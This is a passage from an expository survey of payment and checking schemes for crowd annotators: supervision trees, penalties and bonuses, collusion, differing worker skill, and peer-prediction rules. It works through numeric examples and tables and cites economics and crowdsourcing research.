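Vague information about a worker's level is not enough. Suppose levels 5 and 6 are full, with 3,125 and 15,625 workers, and the platform gives both groups the same label. Five in six of these workers have a superior with that label, and the rest have a superior at level 4. If everyone else with the label answers "A", a worker who also answers "A" can expect about $5 in penalties, while careful work costs at least $26 plus the effort.

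Workers need very little information to avoid this. Each level is *k* times as large as the one above, so the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the workforce *N*, and the number of bits needed to write down a level number grows as log log *N*. Ten thousand workers with five tasks each need six levels, which takes three bits. A billion workers need 13 levels, which takes four bits.

De Alfaro and colleagues prove that no labelling works if its number of distinct labels grows more slowly than this. With too few labels in a very large tree, some group of workers with the same label must be far larger than all the groups above it, which can therefore check only a small share of its members. Nearly everyone in the large group then has a superior from the same group, and giving a fixed answer becomes attractive again.

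The platform should not tell workers much more than their level. If Ana knew that Eva was checking her, she could contact Eva and agree on the answers.

### Numerical grades

For tasks such as marking essays, de Alfaro and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with *c*(*x* − *y*)², where *x* is the worker's grade, *y* is the superior's and *c* sets the size of the penalty. A worker can miss the true grade through random scatter, with variance *σ*², or through a consistent bias *b*, such as grading five points too high. The expected squared error is *v* = *σ*² + *b*². If the superior has variance *s*² and bias *a*, the expected penalty is

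*c*(*σ*² + *b*² − 2*ab* + *s*² + *a*²).

When the superior is unbiased, *a* is zero and the worker minimises *k·f(v)* + *c·v*. The superior's variance adds a constant to the penalty but doesn't affect the worker's best choice. With *c* at 10 cents, a worker with variance 25 expects to lose $5 under an equally precise superior and $12.50 under one with variance 100. In either case, the worker saves 90 cents by reducing their variance to 16. The drift from level to level disappears, and workers at the bottom have as much reason to be precise as those at the top.

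The term −2*ab* can spoil this. If superiors generally grade five points too high, a worker who expects this can lower the penalty by also grading too high. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore assume that workers' biases average to zero when an unbiased checker supervises them. Individual workers may still be harsh or lenient, because someone who doesn't know which superior will do the check cannot lower the penalty by leaning either way. Under this assumption, every worker with low enough effort costs is on target in every equilibrium.

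In practice, workers often err in the same direction. If a class has not learned to recognise a certain programming error, most students will give work that contains it too high a grade. The few who notice the error then do better by not reporting it, unless they expect the supervisor to check their grading.

### Loss of control in firms

The result seems to conflict with an old idea in economics, that firms lose control over their staff as they add layers of management. Williamson (1967) modelled this idea in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. A manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm needs more layers, and each layer passes on only a fraction of the control it receives. If the fraction is 90%, six layers leave 53% of the original control. These losses limit how large a firm can profitably grow. Mookherjee (2009) notes in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a review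 of this literature, that Williamson assumed the loss at each layer without explaining it.

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to derive loss of control from incentives. In their model, supervisors also prefer to shirk and need supervisors of their own. According to Mookherjee, they found no limit on the firm's size. If an owner can profitably run a firm with one layer of workers, the same wage and the same chance of being checked will motivate each further layer of supervisors.

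One supervisor can keep several employees working only if checks are unpredictable. If employees know exactly when someone is watching, they work only then. The supervisor can then keep only one person working at a time, and the owner's own hours limit the size of the firm. Hiding the shared task in a supervision tree has the same purpose as making inspections unpredictable.

In Calvo and Wellisz's model of a firm, a check shows exactly how much an employee worked, and supervisors report it honestly, whereas a check in the supervision tree only compares two answers that may both be wrong. Some control is therefore lost further down the tree, where error rates rise from 8% to nearly 10%, but a large enough penalty limits the loss.

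In Williamson's model, losses of control multiply because the firm's output depends on every layer. In *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, Qian (1994) combined Williamson's approach with Calvo and Wellisz's and found that effort falls from the top of the optimal hierarchy to the bottom. According to Mookherjee, the total effect limits the firm's size because revenue depends on the product of effort at all levels. He objects that the model does not explain why a manager's effort should matter beyond its influence on subordinates.

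The objection seems right for labelling. A mistake by Eva may cost Ana money and weaken her reason to be careful, but it doesn't change the label Ana has already produced. If the upper levels also passed down instructions, however, as when team leaders explain the guidelines to their teams, labels could lose accuracy at each retelling, much as Williamson feared.

### Shared mistakes and careless superiors

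The loss formula multiplies the worker's and the superior's error probabilities, which is correct only if they make mistakes independently. Suppose most workers misread the instructions in the same way on 5% of tasks. They agree on these tasks and lose nothing, while the few who read the instructions correctly disagree with their superiors and are penalized. A worker who understands both the task and the common mistake therefore does better by giving the mistaken answer.

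The supervisor would probably not notice, because three checks at the top of a tree of 10,000 workers have a 14% chance of including any of these tasks. Shared errors are an even greater concern when the workers are copies of similar AI models.

The theorem also assumes that workers believe their superiors respond to the penalty. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2020) criticise the scheme for this, arguing that students have to reason about one another's behaviour and that in a real class some will almost certainly make no effort.

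The model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a fifth of the workers at every level guess regardless of the penalty, and that nobody knows who they are. Being compared with a guesser provides no incentive, so the other workers behave as if the penalty were a fifth smaller. With a penalty of $62.50, their error rate is 13.8%, as in the $50 column. Raising the penalty to about $78 would bring it back to 10%. A few careless superiors therefore make the tree more expensive to run, but it still works if the platform knows roughly how many there are.

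Zarkoob and colleagues prefer to have teaching assistants check students directly, so that accurate grading is a dominant strategy. They reduce the work by making the chance of a check depend on the grade a student reports, but the assistants' workload still grows with the number of assignments. They also describe a method by Goel and Faltings that resembles a shallow tree. It uses golden questions to motivate a small group of workers, then checks everyone else against that group's answers to other tasks. The method gives stronger guarantees than the tree if workers use the same strategy on every task, but someone must prepare the golden questions in advance.

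### Collusion

A Nash equilibrium does not protect against students or workers cheating as a group, which happens in practice. De Alfaro and colleagues' 2015 paper describes a US university class in which 83 students graded one another's homework, five submissions each, over 27 assignments. Students earned marks for agreeing with the consensus. The early homework was easy and often deserved full marks, but many students then began giving the maximum grade to everything, and by the 13th assignment 60% did so. Diligent graders received poor marks for disagreeing with them. The share of students giving only maximum grades fell sharply when the instructor announced a new procedure to penalise them, but the procedure was hastily designed and did not work, and the students went back to inflating grades.

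The researchers later built instructor-based incentives into CrowdGrader, their peer-grading tool. They report that the share of students giving only maximum grades dropped to less than half, and that many of the remaining maximum grades were probably deserved. The results are encouraging, but the researchers compared classes before and after the change without a control group, and didn't separate the effect of the tree from that of direct checks by the instructor.

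The tree protects against such collusion mainly at the top, where the supervisor knows the answers. Colluding workers can overcome this protection cheaply. Suppose all 10,000 workers in the $62.50 example agree to answer "A" every time. The three at level 1 expect to lose about $14 more each than if they worked carefully, while nearly everyone else saves about $23 in effort and penalties. The group could compensate the top three for about $41 in total. The supervisor might notice that one or two of the three answers were wrong, but the scheme provides no response beyond the usual penalty.

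De Alfaro and colleagues assume in the 2015 paper that one kind of collusion does not occur. Students could agree on a formula that turns the text of a submission into an arbitrary grade, and their grades would then match perfectly without anyone reading the submissions. The researchers think this unlikely, because students who received low grades from the formula would object. Annotators who all agree to pick the longer of two replies have no such reason to object, because the bad labels don't harm them.

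Economists have studied similar deals inside firms. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence from the owner. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence. Mookherjee also cites an example by Datta in which inconsistent audit reports from successive layers of the firm deter collusion. Inconsistencies become less likely as the firm grows, so collusion limits the firm's size.

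A platform can make deals between workers harder to arrange by hiding who checks whom. Ichihashi and colleagues find that an employer can also benefit from occasionally appointing one worker to secretly monitor another, because everyone then works in case they are being monitored. Their model does not allow workers to make deals, though, and hidden assignments do little to stop workers from colluding through a simple rule that everyone can follow.

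### Collecting the penalty

If the platform cannot fine workers (economists call this limited liability), it can pay a bonus instead, as with direct checks. At 10% error, about 82% of workers would receive the $62.50 bonus, so bonuses for 10,000 workers would cost roughly $512,500. This is a little less than the $575,000 for direct checks with the same bonus, because mistaken superiors deny the bonus to more people. Careful workers would keep about $40 each after the cost of their effort, while a guesser would get the bonus half the time and average $31. Ichihashi and colleagues get a similar result with bonuses. Even when neighbours work on the same question, each bonus must be at least twice the cost of the effort, since a shirker has an even chance of matching.

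Withholding the bonus also causes disputes. About 1,800 of the 10,000 workers would lose it in each round, including around 900 who had answered the task correctly. If the platform let them all appeal, the supervisor would have to do up to 1,800 extra checks, and the supervisor's load would again grow with the workforce.

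## What a stricter target costs, and workers who cannot meet it

A platform that tightens its error target has to pay workers for more effort and expose them to a larger penalty. The penalty formula of de Alfaro and colleagues can be used to calculate both amounts for the supervision tree. The figures below again assume two-way questions, five tasks per worker and an effort cost of −ln *e* dollars per task. They also assume that the worker's and checker's error rates are exactly at the target, which is close to the rate most workers in a deep tree reach.

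| Error target | Penalty *C* | Effort | Expected fines | Break-even base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 | $11.50 | $11.30 | $22.80 |
| 5% | $111 | $15.00 | $10.60 | $25.50 |
| 1% | $510 | $23.00 | $10.10 | $33.10 |

Effort rises slowly in this example, because every halving of the error probability costs the same $3.47 per batch. The penalty rises much faster, almost in proportion to 1/*ε*. Expected fines hardly move, since a worker and a checker who both err with probability *ε* disagree with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*). Multiplying by the required penalty gives an expected fine of

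2*k*(1 − *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*),

which falls towards 2*k*, or $10, as *ε* approaches zero.

The fines stay nearly constant because the effort cost is logarithmic. If effort instead costs (1 − 2*e*)²/*e* cents per task, tightening the target from 10% to 1% raises the cost of effort per batch from $0.32 to $4.80, the penalty from $6 to $510 and expected fines from $1.08 to $10.10. A platform seldom knows which cost curve its workers face, so it would probably have to try several penalties and measure the resulting error rates to learn what a stricter target costs.

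### Fines for correct answers

When workers and checkers have the same error rate, half of all fines in the tree go to workers who answered correctly. A stricter target makes fines rarer and larger but doesn't change that share. At a 10% target, 18 workers in 100 lose $62.50 each, while at a 1% target, two in 100 lose $510 each.

Workers who foresee these fines will turn the job down unless the base pay covers the fines as well as their effort, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The platform keeps the fines, so its net cost is only what it pays for effort. At a 10% target, it pays $22.80 in base pay and collects $11.30 in fines, for a net cost of $11.50. At a 1% target, the net cost is $23, twice as much for a tenth of the errors, but the platform must collect $510 from someone who has just earned $33.

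Crowd workers can disappear instead of paying, so under limited liability the platform has to offer *C* as a bonus. The average payout per worker is then about $51 at a 10% target, $101 at 5% and $500 at 1%. Tightening the error target from 10% to 1% now raises the cost nearly tenfold. Most of the money is profit for workers, who receive $500 for $23 of effort at the strictest target.

### Cheaper contracts without fines

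In *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, Bohren and Kravitz (2016) look for the cheapest way to pay for classification work that the buyer cannot verify directly. In their main example, a website hires people to screen uploaded images, 5% of which are objectionable. Looking at an image costs a worker 2 cents' worth of time and always reveals the right answer. The site can check an answer only by giving the same image to a second worker, which takes as much effort as the original job.

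With unlimited fines, the site can pay 2 cents per image and rarely check. If it gives one image in 100 to a second worker, a $40 fine for a mismatch removes any gain from skipping the work. The total cost is barely more than 2 cents per image.

Without fines, the site must pay enough for matches that looking at an image earns a worker at least 2 cents more than approving it without looking. A worker who approves everything still matches an attentive colleague 95% of the time, so the payment for a match must be at least 40 cents. An earlier version of the work, *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013), puts the total cost at 80 cents per image, because the site has to pay two workers.

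The site can save most of this by giving each worker a bundle of ten images and paying only if none of the answers conflicts with a colleague's. Someone who approves all ten would match on every image only 60% of the time, so a payment of about 50 cents per bundle is enough if the site checks every image. At the best checking rate, which in this example means sending about four images in five to a second worker, the cost is just under 10 cents per image.

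It also helps to pay more for the rarer answer. Suppose the site pays 40 cents for a match on an objectionable image and 2.1 cents for a match on an acceptable one. Workers who approve everything or flag everything average 2 cents per image. A worker who looks at the images averages 4 cents for effort worth 2 cents, so neither shortcut is better than looking. If the site pays only on images it has checked, and scales the payments up to match, it can check very rarely and bring the cost down to about 4 cents per image. With bundles of ten, the cost approaches the 2 cents that the effort of looking is worth.

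However, workers cannot see whether a colleague has received the same image, so a dishonest site could hide a match, claim that no check took place and keep the money. Bohren and Kravitz consider it unrealistic to assume that the site will always disclose its checks in many large online markets. The estimate of just under 10 cents does not need that assumption, because it is based on a site that also pays for unchecked answers.

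The supervision tree already bundles answers in a sense, since one checked answer decides the penalty for a whole batch. Bohren and Kravitz illustrate the idea with the rock band Van Halen, whose contract with concert venues required a bowl of M&M's with no brown ones. If the singer found a brown one backstage, he had the whole production rechecked.

Demanding a perfect record is much harsher when even careful people make mistakes. A worker and checkers who each get 10% of two-option questions wrong agree on all ten answers in a batch only 14% of the time. Bohren and Kravitz consider three ways for a firm to be more lenient: tolerating some mismatches, giving out smaller batches or checking less often. They find that the firm does best by keeping batches as large as possible and checking less often.

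They also argue that mutual checking is cheaper than golden questions. If two workers do ten tasks each and two of each worker's tasks are golden questions, the firm gets 16 new labels. If the workers instead share two ordinary tasks, they face the same risk of detection and the firm gets 18 for the same wages.

Their case against separate layers of checkers depends on what workers know. In the earlier single-image example, a worker who is certain to be checked needs 40 cents. Suppose the site sends half of the images to a second worker. If workers don't know who is first and who is second, each expects a check two times in three and needs 60 cents, so the site pays an average of 90 cents per image. If the site tells them, first workers expect a check half the time and need 80 cents, while second workers are always checked and need 40 cents, which raises the average to $1.00.

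Neither argument is decisive against the supervision tree. Everyone in the tree can expect to have one answer checked, so no group is checked less and needs higher pay as a result. Bohren and Kravitz also concede that mutual checking on its own always has an equilibrium in which nobody looks at the images, and they suggest adding golden questions to remove it. In the tree, a few answers from the supervisor remove that equilibrium, provided that workers know their level.

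### When workers differ in skill

All these calculations, and the theorem that a large enough penalty puts everyone in the tree on target, assume that every worker has the same effort function. De Alfaro and colleagues then let the functions differ. Each worker knows their own function but only the distribution of the others' functions.

For a worker with effort function *f*ᵤ, they define *σ*ᵤ as the solution of

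*C* = −*f*ᵤ′(*σ*ᵤ)·*k*/(1 − 2*ε*).

On a two-way question, *σ*ᵤ is the error probability the worker would choose if the checker erred exactly at the target rate. The worker is *proficient* if *σ*ᵤ is at most *ε*. Proficiency therefore depends on the penalty as well as the worker, so someone who is not proficient with a $50 penalty may be proficient with a $100 penalty.

The theorem requires the workforce to be proficient on average, meaning that the average of *σ*ᵤ over all workers must be at most *ε*. Every proficient worker is then on target in every equilibrium. (The equilibrium here is of the Bayes-Nash kind, in which each worker makes the best choice given their own costs and the distribution of everyone else's.)

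The proof again works down the tree. A worker's expected loss is linear in the checker's error probability, so a worker with an unknown checker behaves as if the checker had the average error probability. The supervisor checks the workers at level 1 and has an error probability below *ε*, so each of these workers chooses an error probability below their own *σ*ᵤ. Their average is therefore also below *ε*, which gives workers at level 2 the same incentive, and so on to the bottom.

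To see what this means in numbers, let effort cost −*a* ln *e* dollars per task and keep the penalty at $62.50 and the target at 10%. Then *σ*ᵤ is simply *a*/10. Quick workers have *a* = 0.5 and need $1.15 worth of effort per task to reach 10% error. Slow workers have *a* = 1.5 and need $3.45. Quick workers are proficient, with a *σ*ᵤ of 5%, and slow ones are not, with 15%. The following error rates are those that the two groups settle at far down the tree:

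| Share of quick workers | Average *σ*ᵤ | Error of quick workers | Error of slow workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 11% | 5.2% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 14% | 6.0% | 18.1% |
| Almost none | 15% | 6.7% | 20.0% |

With equal numbers of quick and slow workers, the workforce just meets the condition. With 40% quick workers it fails the condition, yet the quick workers' error rate barely changes. Even a single quick worker in a tree of otherwise slow ones stays well within the target. The condition is therefore sufficient for meeting the target but not necessary.

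It still cannot be dropped altogether. If very slow workers (*a* = 2.5) replace the slow ones and make up 60% of the workforce, the average error rate no longer settles at a moderate value, because each level gives the next a weaker incentive. Quick workers have a 4% error rate at level 1, 8.4% at level 6 and 10.9% at level 8. They still meet the target in a six-level tree of 10,000 workers, but not in a much larger tree.

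A workforce can also be "proficient on average" when most of its workers are not proficient. Suppose that 90% of workers have a *σ*ᵤ of 10.5% and the rest have 5%. The average is 9.95%, so the condition holds, but nine in ten workers fall just short of proficiency and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

Checkers' mistakes account for a larger share of a better worker's fines. In the tree with equal numbers of quick and slow workers, the average checker errs 10% of the time. A quick worker disagrees with the checker on 14% of checks and is right in about two-thirds of those, while a slow worker disagrees on 22% and is right in fewer than two-fifths. If a quick worker's checker is slow, more than three-quarters of the quick worker's fines are for correct answers.

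### Too expensive or out of reach

De Alfaro and colleagues concede that even a good scheme "cannot guarantee" that workers who are not proficient will find it worthwhile to meet the target, because accuracy may take them too much effort.

In their model, though, a large enough penalty makes any worker proficient. They assume that the cost of accuracy rises without limit as the error probability approaches zero, but is finite for any error probability above zero. Slow workers become proficient at a penalty of $93.75 and very slow ones at about $156.

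Suppose that the annotator with school-level chemistry who judges replies about drug interactions would get 20% of the questions wrong however long she spent on them, because she lacks the knowledge. De Alfaro and colleagues' model has no such workers. One way to add her is to set the cost of her effort at −ln(*e* − 0.2) dollars per task, which grows without limit as her error rate *e* falls towards 20%. With a $62.50 penalty and checkers who err 10% of the time, she chooses an error rate of 30%.

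No payment rule can bring her error probability below a target of 10%. A payment rule can only change which of her options she prefers, and all of them have an error probability of at least 20%. Mixing options across tasks does not help, because the average is still at least 20%. This holds regardless of who checks her, how often or for how much money, so it applies equally to golden questions, supervision trees and any method of comparing workers with each other. Training, better reference material or easier questions could help her, because they change what she is able to do.

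A platform cannot tell which problem it has from a single error rate, but it could raise the penalty and see how much the rate falls. If checkers err 10% of the time, doubling the penalty to $125 would cut a slow worker's error rate from 15% to 7.5%, but the chemistry annotator's only from 30% to 25%.

Experiments suggest that higher pay does little to reduce many errors. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested four well-known reasoning errors, including the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. They raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The participants, 1,236 college students in Nairobi, took 40% longer to respond, which suggests that they tried harder, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. These problems are designed to mislead, however, so higher pay may improve routine labelling more.

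*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) also found no consistent effect from a smaller performance bonus, in work closer to labelling. In that study, 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested readings of carbon dioxide emissions from company reports. The participants may have been close to their limits, or the bonus may have been too small to matter. Either way, a platform should not assume that its workers have the smooth effort curves of the model.

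On some tasks, nearly all workers may be unable to meet the target. Liu and colleagues cite several studies that found more than 20% of labels in preference datasets were noisy. If much of this noise comes from real differences in taste, even careful annotators cannot meet a target of 10% disagreement with the supervisor, whatever the platform pays.

### Honest work below the target

Pay can still affect whether the chemistry annotator does her best and reports what she believes. On a question with two possible answers and independent errors, the tree rewards her for honesty. If she is 70% sure that the first reply is right and her checker errs 10% of the time, reporting the first reply gives her a 66% chance of matching the checker, compared with 34% for reporting the other.

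But forming an opinion takes effort, and she gains less from it than other workers do. At a penalty of $62.50, careful work costs her $32.80 in effort and expected fines. If guessing takes no effort, it costs her only $31.25 in fines, so she will guess. Once the penalty exceeds about $72, careful work is cheaper and she stops guessing, though the penalty can't get her to the target. At $125, careful work saves her about $10 per batch, and she gets 25% of her answers wrong instead of half.

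Honesty is harder to reward when one answer is much more common than the other. Only 5% of Bohren and Kravitz's images are objectionable. If she screens them and misjudges 20% of both the objectionable and the acceptable ones, an image that looks objectionable to her has only a 17% chance of being so. If the site pays the same for every match, she will approve everything. Her error rate is then 5%, which would meet the target, but the site learns nothing from her answers. An error target makes sense on such tasks only if it is below the error rate of someone who always gives the common answer, or if the site sets separate targets for the two kinds of image.

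The higher payment for matches on objectionable images largely solves this problem. When an accurate colleague checks her work, she earns an average of 7 cents for flagging an image that looks objectionable to her and 1.7 cents for approving it. So if she has looked at the image, she reports what she saw. To make looking worthwhile for someone with her error rate, the site would have to raise both match payments by two-thirds, to about 67 cents for objectionable images and 3.5 cents for the rest.

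### Raising the penalty

A higher penalty gets slow workers to meet the target, but it can be expensive. In the tree with equal numbers of quick and slow workers, raising the penalty from $62.50 to $93.75 lowers error rates to about 3% for quick workers and 9% for slow ones, which puts both groups on target. About $87 would be enough in practice, because quick workers are better checkers than the definition of proficiency assumes. If the platform can collect fines, the base pay that slow workers need to break even rises only from $28 to about $31. If it has to pay bonuses instead, the average payout per worker rises from $51 to $83, partly because quick workers also get the larger bonus.

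Raising the penalty soon does little to reduce errors among workers who cannot get their error rate below a certain level. At a penalty of $625, the chemistry annotator errs 21% of the time and expects to lose about $168 in fines per batch. A penalty ten times as large would lower her error rate only to 20.1%, but would raise her expected fines to more than $1,600.

A moderate increase can still protect the workers below her. Suppose that a quarter of the workforce has her effort function and the rest have the usual −ln *e*. With a penalty of $62.50, the ordinary workers' error rate is 12.2%, because they often have a poor checker. Raising the penalty to about $71.50 brings their rate back to 10%, while the others remain at 30%. The platform then knows what error rate to expect from its ordinary workers, but a quarter of its labels still come from people who fall far short of the target.

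### Loosening the target

A worker's loss does not depend on the target, so announcing that 15% error is now acceptable changes nobody's behaviour. The platform saves money only if it also lowers the penalty, and then the quick workers take less care too. With equal numbers of quick and slow workers, cutting the penalty from $62.50 to $45 raises the quick workers' error rate from 5% to 8.3% and the slow workers' from 15% to 25%. The average bonus falls from $51 to about $32.50.

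In the example with identical workers, loosening the target beyond 25% saves the platform nothing more. Error rates in a deep tree settle only if the penalty is at least $40, which is the amount the formula gives for a 25% target.

A platform can accept less accurate answers and combine several of them. If three people independently answer a two-way question and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. But under the usual function, the three answers cost $4.83 in effort, while one person could reach a 10% error rate for $2.30. Buying three answers makes sense mainly when no available worker can reach the target alone.

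The gain also depends on people making different mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether AI-written statements were accurate. Without AI help, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five or six ratings per statement raised this to 80.6%. Five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 90%. Some statements evidently misled many raters, and hiring more raters like them would do little to correct those errors.

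### Excluding weak workers

If the platform could identify the slow workers and let them go, it could pay much less. A penalty or bonus of $31.25 is enough to keep a workforce of quick workers within 10% error. The remaining workers would have to do twice as many tasks, and the bonus for a batch of ten would be $62.50 again, but the average payout per task would fall from about $10.25 to $5.13.

Finding the slow workers takes the most effort. In the mixed tree, quick workers disagree with their checkers 14% of the time and slow workers 22%. Telling a slow worker from a quick one, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 245 comparisons. Since the tree produces one comparison for every five tasks, each worker would have to do more than 1,200 tasks first. The supervisor could instead use about 90 direct checks per worker, but that would mean 900,000 checks for a workforce of 10,000.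 Someone like the chemistry annotator is easier to identify, because telling an error rate of 30% from one of 10% takes about 40 direct checks.

An error rate also does not show why someone performs badly. A platform that dismisses everyone with an error rate above 10% will lose capable people who reasonably made less effort because the penalty was low, along with those who could never have met the target. A slow worker who knows they are on trial may also work unusually hard until the trial ends.

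Fines can partly sort workers without any measurement. In the tree with equal numbers of quick and slow workers, effort and expected fines cost a quick worker about $16 per batch, a slow worker $28, and the chemistry annotator more than $31 even if she guesses. If the platform offers $20 in base pay and workers know their own abilities, only the quick workers will accept. Replacing fines with bonuses removes this filter. With a $62.50 bonus and no fines, a quick worker nets about $46, a slow worker nets about $34.50, and the chemistry annotator can average $31 by guessing, so all of them have a reason to stay.

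## Comparing workers with each other when no answer is trusted

A supervision tree needs very few trusted answers, but sometimes none are available. A company may have no expert who can judge replies about drug interactions, and nobody can say with authority which of two short stories is better. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that require no trusted answers. The platform pays workers according to a statistical comparison of their reports with other workers' reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same idea to evaluating and training language models.

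### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, *output agreement*, gives two workers the same item and pays both of them if their answers match. Suppose Ana and Ben label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, and 70% of the replies are safe. Each of them is right 90% of the time after careful reading, which costs 10 cents' worth of effort per reply. A match pays each of them $1. Ana's average earnings per reply, after effort, are then:

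| | Ben reads carefully | Ben always answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reads carefully | 72 cents | 56 cents |
| Ana always answers "safe" | 66 cents | 100 cents |

If Ben reads carefully, Ana does best by reading carefully too, so honest work is a Nash equilibrium. Another is for both to always answer "safe", which pays each of them 28 cents more. Equilibria in which the reports reveal nothing about the items are called *uninformative*. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that every form of peer prediction has them. If nobody else's report depends on the item, a worker gains nothing by looking at it.

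Output agreement also discourages honest reports of rare answers, as in Bohren and Kravitz's image-screening job. If workers there judge 90% of each kind of image correctly, a worker who flags an image has only a 36% chance of matching a colleague.

A rule called the *peer truth serum* corrects for this by dividing the payment for a match by how common the answer is. Careful workers flag 14% of the images, so a match on a flag pays $7.14 and a match on an approval pays $1.16. A worker who sees an image that looks objectionable now earns an average of $2.55 by flagging it and $0.75 by approving it. But if the platform fixes these rates in advance, workers who agree to flag everything earn $7.14 per image, while honest ones average $1.25. If it uses the frequencies in the actual reports, flagging everything pays only $1 per image, because every report is a flag.

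### Experiments with people

Workers may not notice that they would earn more by all giving the same answer, or may be too honest to do it. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) with 1,988 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Players imagined themselves as children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown could not check the reports, and paid each player according to what everyone reported.

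Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier reports. Each player received $1 plus their average reward per round, which lay between 10 cents and $1.50. The researchers tried four payment rules:

| Payment rule | Pay if all give the same answer | Average pay if all are honest | Games that settled on a coordinated answer | Games that settled on honesty |
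|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches pay, most for "M&M's" | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% on "M&M's" | About 5% |
| Matches pay the same for both sweets | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Unanimous players gain by switching | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
| Unanimous answers pay very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, a third of the players claimed to have M&M's throughout and another third switched to doing so. Under the second, neither claim paid more, so players settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Several said afterwards that they had done this deliberately. The last two rules stopped most groups from coordinating but did not make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players reported almost at random.

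Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round. Flat pay may still not work for labelling, because annotators can save effort by not reading, whereas the players learned which sweet they had without effort. The experiment shows that ordinary people quickly find the profitable uniform answer when they have the chance, although small groups that play together repeatedly and see each other's reports can coordinate more easily than thousands of annotators who never meet.

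Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe the experimental record as mixed. One encouraging study they cite, by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), gave online workers a content analysis task under various social and financial incentives. Workers were more accurate when their pay made them think about how their peers would answer, while most other incentives had weak effects. One successful incentive was a description of the *Bayesian truth serum*, a rule under which people also predict others' answers. Telling workers that honest answers are rewarded may have helped as much as the rule itself. In a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), psychologists under this rule admitted to more questionable research practices than those in a control group.

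### Subtracting chance agreement

When each worker labels several items, the platform can estimate how often two workers would match by luck and subtract it. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a rule of this kind for questions with two answers. For an item that both Ana and Ben labelled, Ana receives

(1 if they match, otherwise 0) − [*a·b* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)].

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of "safe" answers that Ana and Ben gave on items they did not have in common. The part in square brackets is the chance that two unrelated answers would match.

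Suppose Ana answered "safe" on 7 of her 10 other items and Ben on 6 of his. At those rates, two unrelated answers would match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. If one unit is worth $1, a match earns Ana 46 cents and a mismatch costs her 54 cents, which the platform can take out of her base pay. If both always answer "safe", they match every time, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing beyond base pay.

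On average, careful workers match on 82% of replies and would match on 55% by chance. They earn 27 cents per reply, or 17 cents after subtracting the cost of their effort. Someone who always answers "safe" earns zero on average, whatever the colleague does, so honest work pays better than giving the same answer every time.

Other equilibria remain. If Ben guesses, Ana has no reason to read, and both earn nothing. If both read carefully and then report the opposite of what they believe, they match as often as honest workers and earn the same, so a platform without trusted answers cannot tell them from honest workers.

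Liu and Chen also use match rates to estimate accuracy. If all workers are right with the same probability *p* and make independent mistakes, two workers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A match rate of 82% therefore implies that *p* is 90% (or 10%, if they reverse their answers). The platform can test how different bonuses affect accuracy without checking any labels. Because workers might slack off during the trial to get a larger bonus later, Liu and Chen divide them into two groups so that a worker's current reports don't affect that worker's own future bonus. The estimate relies on mistakes being independent. If everyone always answers "safe", the formula gives an accuracy of 100% even when some items are unsafe.

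A stronger version makes honest reporting the best choice whatever strategy the colleague uses. This requires the average payment to equal a *mutual information*, a measure of how closely two workers' reports are related. The measure must be zero for unrelated reports, and neither worker may be able to raise it by distorting their answers. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, work out how many shared tasks such payments require. With three or fewer tasks, the only possible measure is always zero. With four or five tasks and two possible answers, the only nonzero measure, apart from rescaled versions, is determinant mutual information, which Yuqing Kong proposed. With six or more tasks, there are others.

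With four shared replies, the platform can calculate the payment by splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the pairs' scores. A pair scores +1 if Ana and Ben agree that one reply is safe and the other unsafe. It scores −1 if each calls only one reply safe, but not the same one. Any other pair scores 0. In the example, careful workers would receive +1 about 8% of the time, −1 about 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found that the rule did poorly in simulations because its scores were so noisy. The rule also protects honest reporting better than it motivates effort, because if Ben guesses, Ana's average payment is zero whether or not she reads the replies.

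### Bonuses with a pass mark

When chance agreement is subtracted from workers' scores, honest reporting earns the highest score on average. But many platforms prefer to pay a fixed bonus to everyone whose score clears a pass mark. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honesty may not be the best strategy under such a bonus.

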